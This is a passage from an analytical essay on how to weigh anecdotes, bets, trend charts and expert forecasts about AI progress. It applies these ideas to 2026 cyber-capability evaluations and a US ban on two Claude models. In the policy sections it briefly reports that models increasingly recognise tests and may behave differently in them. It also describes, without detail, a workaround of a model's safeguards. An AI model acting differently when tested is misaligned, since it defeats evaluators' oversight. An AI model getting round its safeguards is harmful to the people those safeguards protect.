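However, forecasters who failed to update were still at fault, even if the questions were correlated. Steinhardt's superforecasters had a year of results to learn from and still forecast too low. LEAP's members had METR's published doubling times and predicted less progress than the slowest of them implied. These mistakes were avoidable at the time, which makes them better evidence about forecasting methods than another surprising benchmark score.

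### Forecasts that were too fast

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions made between 2018 and 2025. It counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018, for example, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It scored this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to US export controls. However, some of the deals it predicted, such as mergers between chip companies, never went through.

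Most of these predictions are that something will happen within a year, so they can be wrong about timing only if it happens later. A forecast of a benchmark score can be too high or too low. Many of the review's misses, like those of AI Forecast Ledger, overestimated the pace of change, while the panels' misses were mostly underestimates. This is partly because the questions were different, and not just the people answering them.

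Companies can also overestimate their own growth. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relays an October report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below its earlier projections. Three months before that report, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed the superforecasters' forecast for the end of the year. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may also prove too optimistic.

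## How much weight to give each kind of evidence

Most of the people in this table had real evidence, but for a narrower claim than the one they made.

| Claim | Evidence behind it | Direction of error | What exposed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A program will beat David Levy at chess by 1978 | Experts' judgement, backed by even-money bets | Too fast | The 1978 match |
| AI saved experienced developers 20 percent of their time in early 2025 | The developers' own estimates | Too favourable to AI | METR's timings of randomly assigned jobs |
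| AI saved developers 4 to 18 percent of their time from August 2025 | METR's second experiment | Probably too low | Developers said they had held back jobs that suited AI |
| Coding agents became far more useful in late 2025 | Daily use by Karpathy and Willison | Right about the change, size unknown | Later code counts and model tests agreed |
| Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff four times as productive | A staff survey | Probably too high | No direct test, but Anthropic itself expected a lower figure |
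| GPT-5 solved ten open Erdős problems | Correct proofs | Overstated | Thomas Bloom, who knew what "open" meant on his site |
| AI has at most a 25 percent chance of writing top number theory papers by 2030 | Litt's knowledge of mathematics and the models | Too slow | The mathematical results of 2026 |
| AI will reach at most one of seven milestones by 2026 | Low test scores in early 2022 | Too slow | Minerva, then GPT-4 |
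| Imagen can draw three of the five agreed scenes | A handful of pictures | Too early | Outside evaluators |
| Hospitals should stop training radiologists | Progress in image recognition | Too fast | Hiring and pay data |
| AI will write 90 percent of code within six months | What Amodei saw at Anthropic | Too fast for the world, closer for Anthropic | Figures from other companies |
| An olympiad gold by July 2025 has a 2.3 percent chance | Superforecasters' judgement | Too slow | The contest |
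| Agents solve most problems in SWE-bench Verified | Automatic tests | Too favourable to AI | Maintainers, who would have rejected about half the passing changes |

People mostly underestimated AI on tests and well-defined problems, but they mostly overestimated its effect on jobs, how widely it would be adopted and how much time it would save. Those outcomes depend on what people and institutions do with a model. Levy's opponents are the main exception, since they expected too much of AI on a well-defined task.

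Kevin Weil and Matthew Barnett could have caught their mistakes by checking their evidence beforehand, but nobody could have known in 2016 how many radiologists hospitals would want in 2026.

Several of the cases in the table are famous because somebody turned out to be wrong, so the table is not a reliable basis for estimating error rates.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

One verified success shows that AI can do something, but it is almost no evidence that AI can do it reliably. A model that succeeds on its only try could easily have a true success rate of 50 percent, and even a model with a 5 percent rate would succeed on a single try one time in 20. With *n* successes in *n* independent tries, the lowest success rate consistent with the results at the usual 95 percent confidence level is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. Ten successes in ten tries rule out rates below about 74 percent. Showing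 that a model succeeds at least 99 percent of the time takes 299 successes in a row.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. Twenty failures in 20 tries rule out a success rate above about 14 percent, but only for the model, prompt, tools and kind of task used in those tries.

Estimating a rate of progress requires measurements that are far enough apart in time. Suppose a model's measured score on some open-ended scale doubles in six months, and each measurement could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. The true change could be anything from a slight fall to a 4.5-fold rise. If the measured score keeps doubling every six months for two years, it rises 16-fold, and with the same errors the true doubling time could be anywhere from 4.6 to 8.5 months. The errors matter less over two years because the change is much larger.

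Adoption has to be measured directly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, but across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the rate was probably below 10 percent. Benchmark scores could not have predicted these differences, because people everywhere were using much the same models.

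Forecasts of social effects have also been worse than forecasts of the technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*. In 2021 he published a description of the years up to 2026. His predictions about the technology were "eerily accurate", but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he conceded. They also note that few people foresaw how many users would treat chatbots as companions, and that the AI manipulation of elections many had expected did not happen. A good record of predicting benchmarks is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecasts about benchmarks, but a weaker reason to trust their forecasts about what society will do with the models.

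### Ten posts about one launch

Weak evidence adds up quickly when it is independent. Suppose an engineer is 60 percent likely to post something enthusiastic about a new model if it is a real advance, and 50 percent likely if it isn't. Each post then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Ten independent posts multiply the odds by 1.2<sup>10</sup>, or about 6.2, so a reader who initially thought the model was 20 percent likely to be a real advance should now think it is 61 percent likely.

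Now suppose all ten engineers are reacting to the same launch video. The video has a 60 percent chance of making them all enthusiastic if the model is a real advance, and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. Either all ten post praise or none do, so the other nine posts add no evidence beyond the first. The likelihood ratio for all ten is still 1.2, and the reader should move only from 20 percent to 23 percent.

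Real posts fall somewhere in between. The formula for correlated forecasting questions gives a rough idea here too. With a correlation of 0.5, ten posts count as about 1.8 independent ones, which takes the reader to 26 percent. (All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the correlation between posts on X.)

Reports that could easily have disagreed are therefore more useful. An account from a different industry, or from someone who tried the model before reading others' opinions of it, deserves more weight than another reply in the same thread. Sceptics' evidence should be discounted in the same way, because a hundred people sharing the same screenshot of a chatbot miscounting letters are evidence of only one error.

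### Adjusting a trend for a surprise

A trend line is usually the best starting point for a forecast, but forecasters must still decide how to respond when a result lands far above it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced this problem in spring 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly. The biggest gain was on simulated multi-step attacks.

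In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon for cybersecurity tasks was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, at 80 percent reliability. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI said it could not tell whether this was an isolated break or the start of a new trend.

A forecaster can consider more than one explanation for a result that departs from the trend. In an invented example, a time horizon is 4 hours in January and has been doubling every six months, so it would reach 8 hours in July if the trend held. A new model reaches 16 hours that month, and outsiders confirm the result. At least three explanations are possible, and each leads to a different forecast for the following July.

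| Explanation | How to extend the line | Forecast for next July | Initial weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model came early, and others will fall back to the old line | From 8 hours, doubling every six months | 32 hours | 30% |
| A one-off jump | From 16 hours, doubling every six months | 64 hours | 50% |
| A faster trend | From 16 hours, doubling every three months | 256 hours | 20% |

Before the surprise, the forecast was 32 hours. The median is now 64 hours, with a one in five chance of a far higher figure. That is a large revision, but much smaller than the eightfold increase from drawing a new line through the last two data points.

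The next result helps to distinguish the explanations, which imply about 11, 23 and 32 hours for October. Suppose the best model then reaches 30 hours, and the forecaster thinks a result that high had a 5 percent chance under the first explanation, 30 percent under the second and 50 percent under the third. Multiplying these chances by the initial weights and rescaling gives new probabilities of 6, 57 and 38 percent. The probability of a faster trend has nearly doubled, but a one-off jump is still the most likely explanation.

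Setting the initial weights requires judgement, which past surprises can inform. AISI and METR have both repeatedly shortened their estimates of doubling times, which is a reason to give a faster trend more than a token weight. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss is a reason for caution, since it may have been a brief period of catching up.

Some surprising events cannot be plotted as a trend. In his September 2026 post, Aaronson recalled that 20 years earlier, sceptical computer scientists, himself included, would have said they would start to worry when AI agents broke out of containment or solved Millennium Prize Problems. He complained that each time such an event happens now, people name a new one that would really change their minds.

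His complaint is fair. Writing down in advance what would count as evidence makes it harder to explain a result away, or to treat whatever happened this week as the decisive sign. But Aaronson concludes that the Singularity, a runaway acceleration of technology, has already started. His old list is a very good reason to drop the confidence of 2006, but it can't support that conclusion by itself, because nobody had tested whether solving famous problems leads to such an acceleration.

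### Why vivid cases persuade

People may give a striking case too much weight even when they know better. In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter than by their third. Paying people for accuracy in a version of the task made no difference.

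In another experiment, people heard a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 participants, 80 wrongly thought the list had more people of the sex with the famous names. People who try to recall how experts' AI predictions have turned out face a similar problem, because Hinton and Musk come to mind much more easily than the median member of a forecasting panel.

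In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. People seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there, which falls far short when each step is a multiplication. Forecasters have more time, but anyone who judges AI's growth by the last small step they noticed could make a similar mistake.

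Easily remembered examples can therefore make AI's successes or failures seem more common than they are, while intuition about compound growth can make future progress seem slower than it will be, and these biases don't necessarily cancel out.

Vivid stories don't always persuade people more than statistics do. *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect*, a 1982 review by the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson, found little experimental support for the popular idea that vivid information is generally more persuasive than dull information. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, also noted that vividness often had no effect on people's attitudes and could weaken a message as well as strengthen it.

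More recent work suggests that the effect depends on what is at stake. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers and found that anecdotes were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected them personally, and less persuasive when engagement was low. A later meta-analysis of environmental messages, *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion* (Choi, Chen and Guo, 2025), found that stories increased people's sense of risk, while the effect of statistics depended more on the circumstances.

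None of these experiments was about AI progress, so applying them here takes some guesswork. They suggest that people with a lot at stake, such as a translator reading about AI translation or a minister hearing about a cyberattack, are more likely to overreact to an anecdote than a hobbyist forecasting a benchmark. This is a problem because the people with the most at stake often have to make the decisions.

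### Evidence for governments

Policymakers usually have to decide before the evidence is good, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Evidence about AI's risks emerges more slowly than AI changes, and companies keep much of what they know to themselves. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave society unprotected. The report, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, makes no policy recommendations by design.

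The dilemma is less severe for precautions that impose a small burden. If a precaution imposes a burden of size *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H*, it is worth taking when the probability of the harm is above *C*/*H*. If the burden is a hundredth of the harm, the probability only needs to be above 1 percent, so a single credible demonstration may be enough. If the burden is half the harm, the probability needs to be above 50 percent, and the decision should rest on repeated tests. A precaution that is easy to reverse also needs less evidence than a permanent one.

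This rule needs a probability, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody has a usable one for the most extreme risks. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and records of smaller ones. Human extinction caused by AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so estimates rest on personal judgement and vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at between 0.25 and 12 percent. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 percent.

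A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. Suppose one forecaster always states the correct probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. The second will overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to tell the two apart reliably by Brier score. They also argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and that a number someone arrived at by intuition isn't one.

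They do see a use for forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because such forecasts come true or fail often enough to show forecasters' skill. For extreme risks, they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk.

In a reply under the essay, a reader identifies its weakest point. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, so policies should also make sense if the risk is high. Calling a risk negligible is also a probability judgement, and it is vaguer than an estimate of 0.38 percent.

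Defenders of forecasting add that changes in an estimate can be informative even when the estimate itself is doubtful. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34 percent in mid-December 2021 and 70 percent on February 11, 2022, about two weeks before it happened. However, wars have precedents, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of events that have them.

The subject experts in the tournament did better than the superforecasters on the four AI questions that have since resolved. This counts against one of the essay's supporting claims, which was that if one trusted either group, it should be the superforecasters, because subject experts usually forecast less well. The result doesn't make the experts' extinction estimates right, and the essay's main argument still holds.

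Trend data can't establish how likely an AI catastrophe is. titotal's blog post *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* points out that a trend line through deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction. That line would measure today's AI, while the worry is about systems that don't exist yet. The most defensible use of forecasts in policy is therefore to help a government decide when to expect a capability and how long it has to prepare, rather than to settle how likely a catastrophe is.

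### The June 2026 ban on two Claude models

On June 12, 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The ban covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company shut off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) is the main account of why the government issued the directive, since the government's letter gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which someone used the method to find a few known, minor software flaws. Anthropic said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any workaround.

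Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and officials may have known more than they told the company. But if its account is right, the demonstration showed only that one narrow workaround existed. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry has weaknesses of this kind. If testers would find one in 99 percent of badly protected models and 95 percent of well protected ones, finding one has a likelihood ratio of 1.04, which is almost no evidence that Fable 5 was unusually dangerous.

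There is a good argument for taking single demonstrations more seriously in security than elsewhere. An attacker may need to succeed only once, so it is sometimes enough to show that AI can do something at least once. The government still needed to know whether the model let attackers do something they could not already do with another model.

AISI had reported in May that GPT-5.5, from a competing company, had also beaten the cyber trend. That result fits Anthropic's claim that the capability was not unique, though AISI had tested Mythos Preview, not Fable 5 with its safeguards bypassed. The most useful evidence would have come from running the workaround many times on flaws of varying difficulty and giving the same tasks to other public models.

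We can also use the trend to estimate what a delay would achieve. The cyber time horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, so it grows by about 10 percent in 19 days, the time that Fable 5 was unavailable. A pause that short might give officials time to investigate or defenders time to fix a specific flaw, but it would hardly change how capable the next models were.

According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), the government let a group of trusted US organisations use Mythos 5 from June 26 and lifted the controls four days later. The article argues that the reversals confused markets and that the ban cut off allies' safety institutes and cyber defenders. Officials may have learned something between the two decisions, so the quick reversal doesn't prove that the first was wrong. But outsiders can't tell whether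 it was, because officials published no test that the models had failed in June and passed in July.

### Measured thresholds and alarming events

On June 2, ten days before the ban, the same government had issued an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models before release. The law firm Skadden's summary, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), describes a classified benchmarking process and government access for up to 30 days. California Insider explains that a model's measured cyber capabilities would determine whether the framework covered it.

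A threshold like this applies to every company, and a government can choose it before knowing whose model will cross it. The threshold can also include a safety margin, which must be larger if capabilities double faster. Suppose officials consider a cyber time horizon of 10 hours dangerous and need six months to prepare. They should start preparing when the horizon reaches 5.9 hours if it doubles every eight months, or 4.1 hours if it doubles every 4.7 months.

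We can judge the length of the review period in the same way. Chatham House reports that lobbying cut it from 90 days to 30. At a 4.7-month doubling time, the best models' horizon grows by about 56 percent in 90 days and 16 percent in 30, so the shorter period gives defenders much less of a head start.

But a threshold works only if someone has chosen the right quantity and can still measure it. Some existing rules base their thresholds on the computing power used in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies can now also improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers, which a training threshold doesn't count. It also reports that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently in them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May 2026 the newest models were starting to outgrow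 AISI's cyber tests.

Uncertainty is another problem near a threshold. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so no one could have said with confidence whether the model was above or below a 10-hour threshold. The rule has to state in advance how to count a model in that position.

Policies that respond to events can deal with dangers that nobody thought to measure, but they depend on which demonstration happens to reach an official, and research on anecdotes suggests that a frightening one will be especially persuasive. They can also treat similar companies differently. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach in June as case-by-case intervention without clear rules, and the Brennan Center (2026) thought the Fable 5 ban might preview how the new order would work.

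A threshold loses some of its advantages over an improvised decision when it is secret. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the government finalised its framework in early August but declined to publish it. Some secrecy about cyber tests is reasonable because companies could train on published questions, but that doesn't justify hiding which capability is measured, which score matters and what happens when a model reaches it.

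The two approaches work best together. An alarming demonstration could automatically start a short investigation that runs the same standard tests on several companies' models, but only a measured result could justify a long restriction. If the danger looked immediate, officials could impose a temporary limit that expired unless the tests supported it. Under these rules, the government could have acted just as quickly in June 2026, but it would have had to show within weeks what made Fable 5 different.

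### Questions to ask

Of an anecdote or demonstration:

- What exactly did the AI do, and did someone who could recognise a mistake check it?
- How many attempts were there, and would the story have spread if this one had gone the other way?
- How would the same person have done without AI, or with last year's model?

Of a bet or prediction:

- What odds did the bettor accept, and what is the lowest probability that would justify them?
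- Could the bettor win on the wording and still be wrong about AI?
- Is the prediction about what AI can do, or about what people will do with it?

Of a chart:

- How close is the measured quantity to the one that matters for the decision?
- How much does the forecast change if the line starts a year later?
- Is there enough room left on the scale to show further progress?
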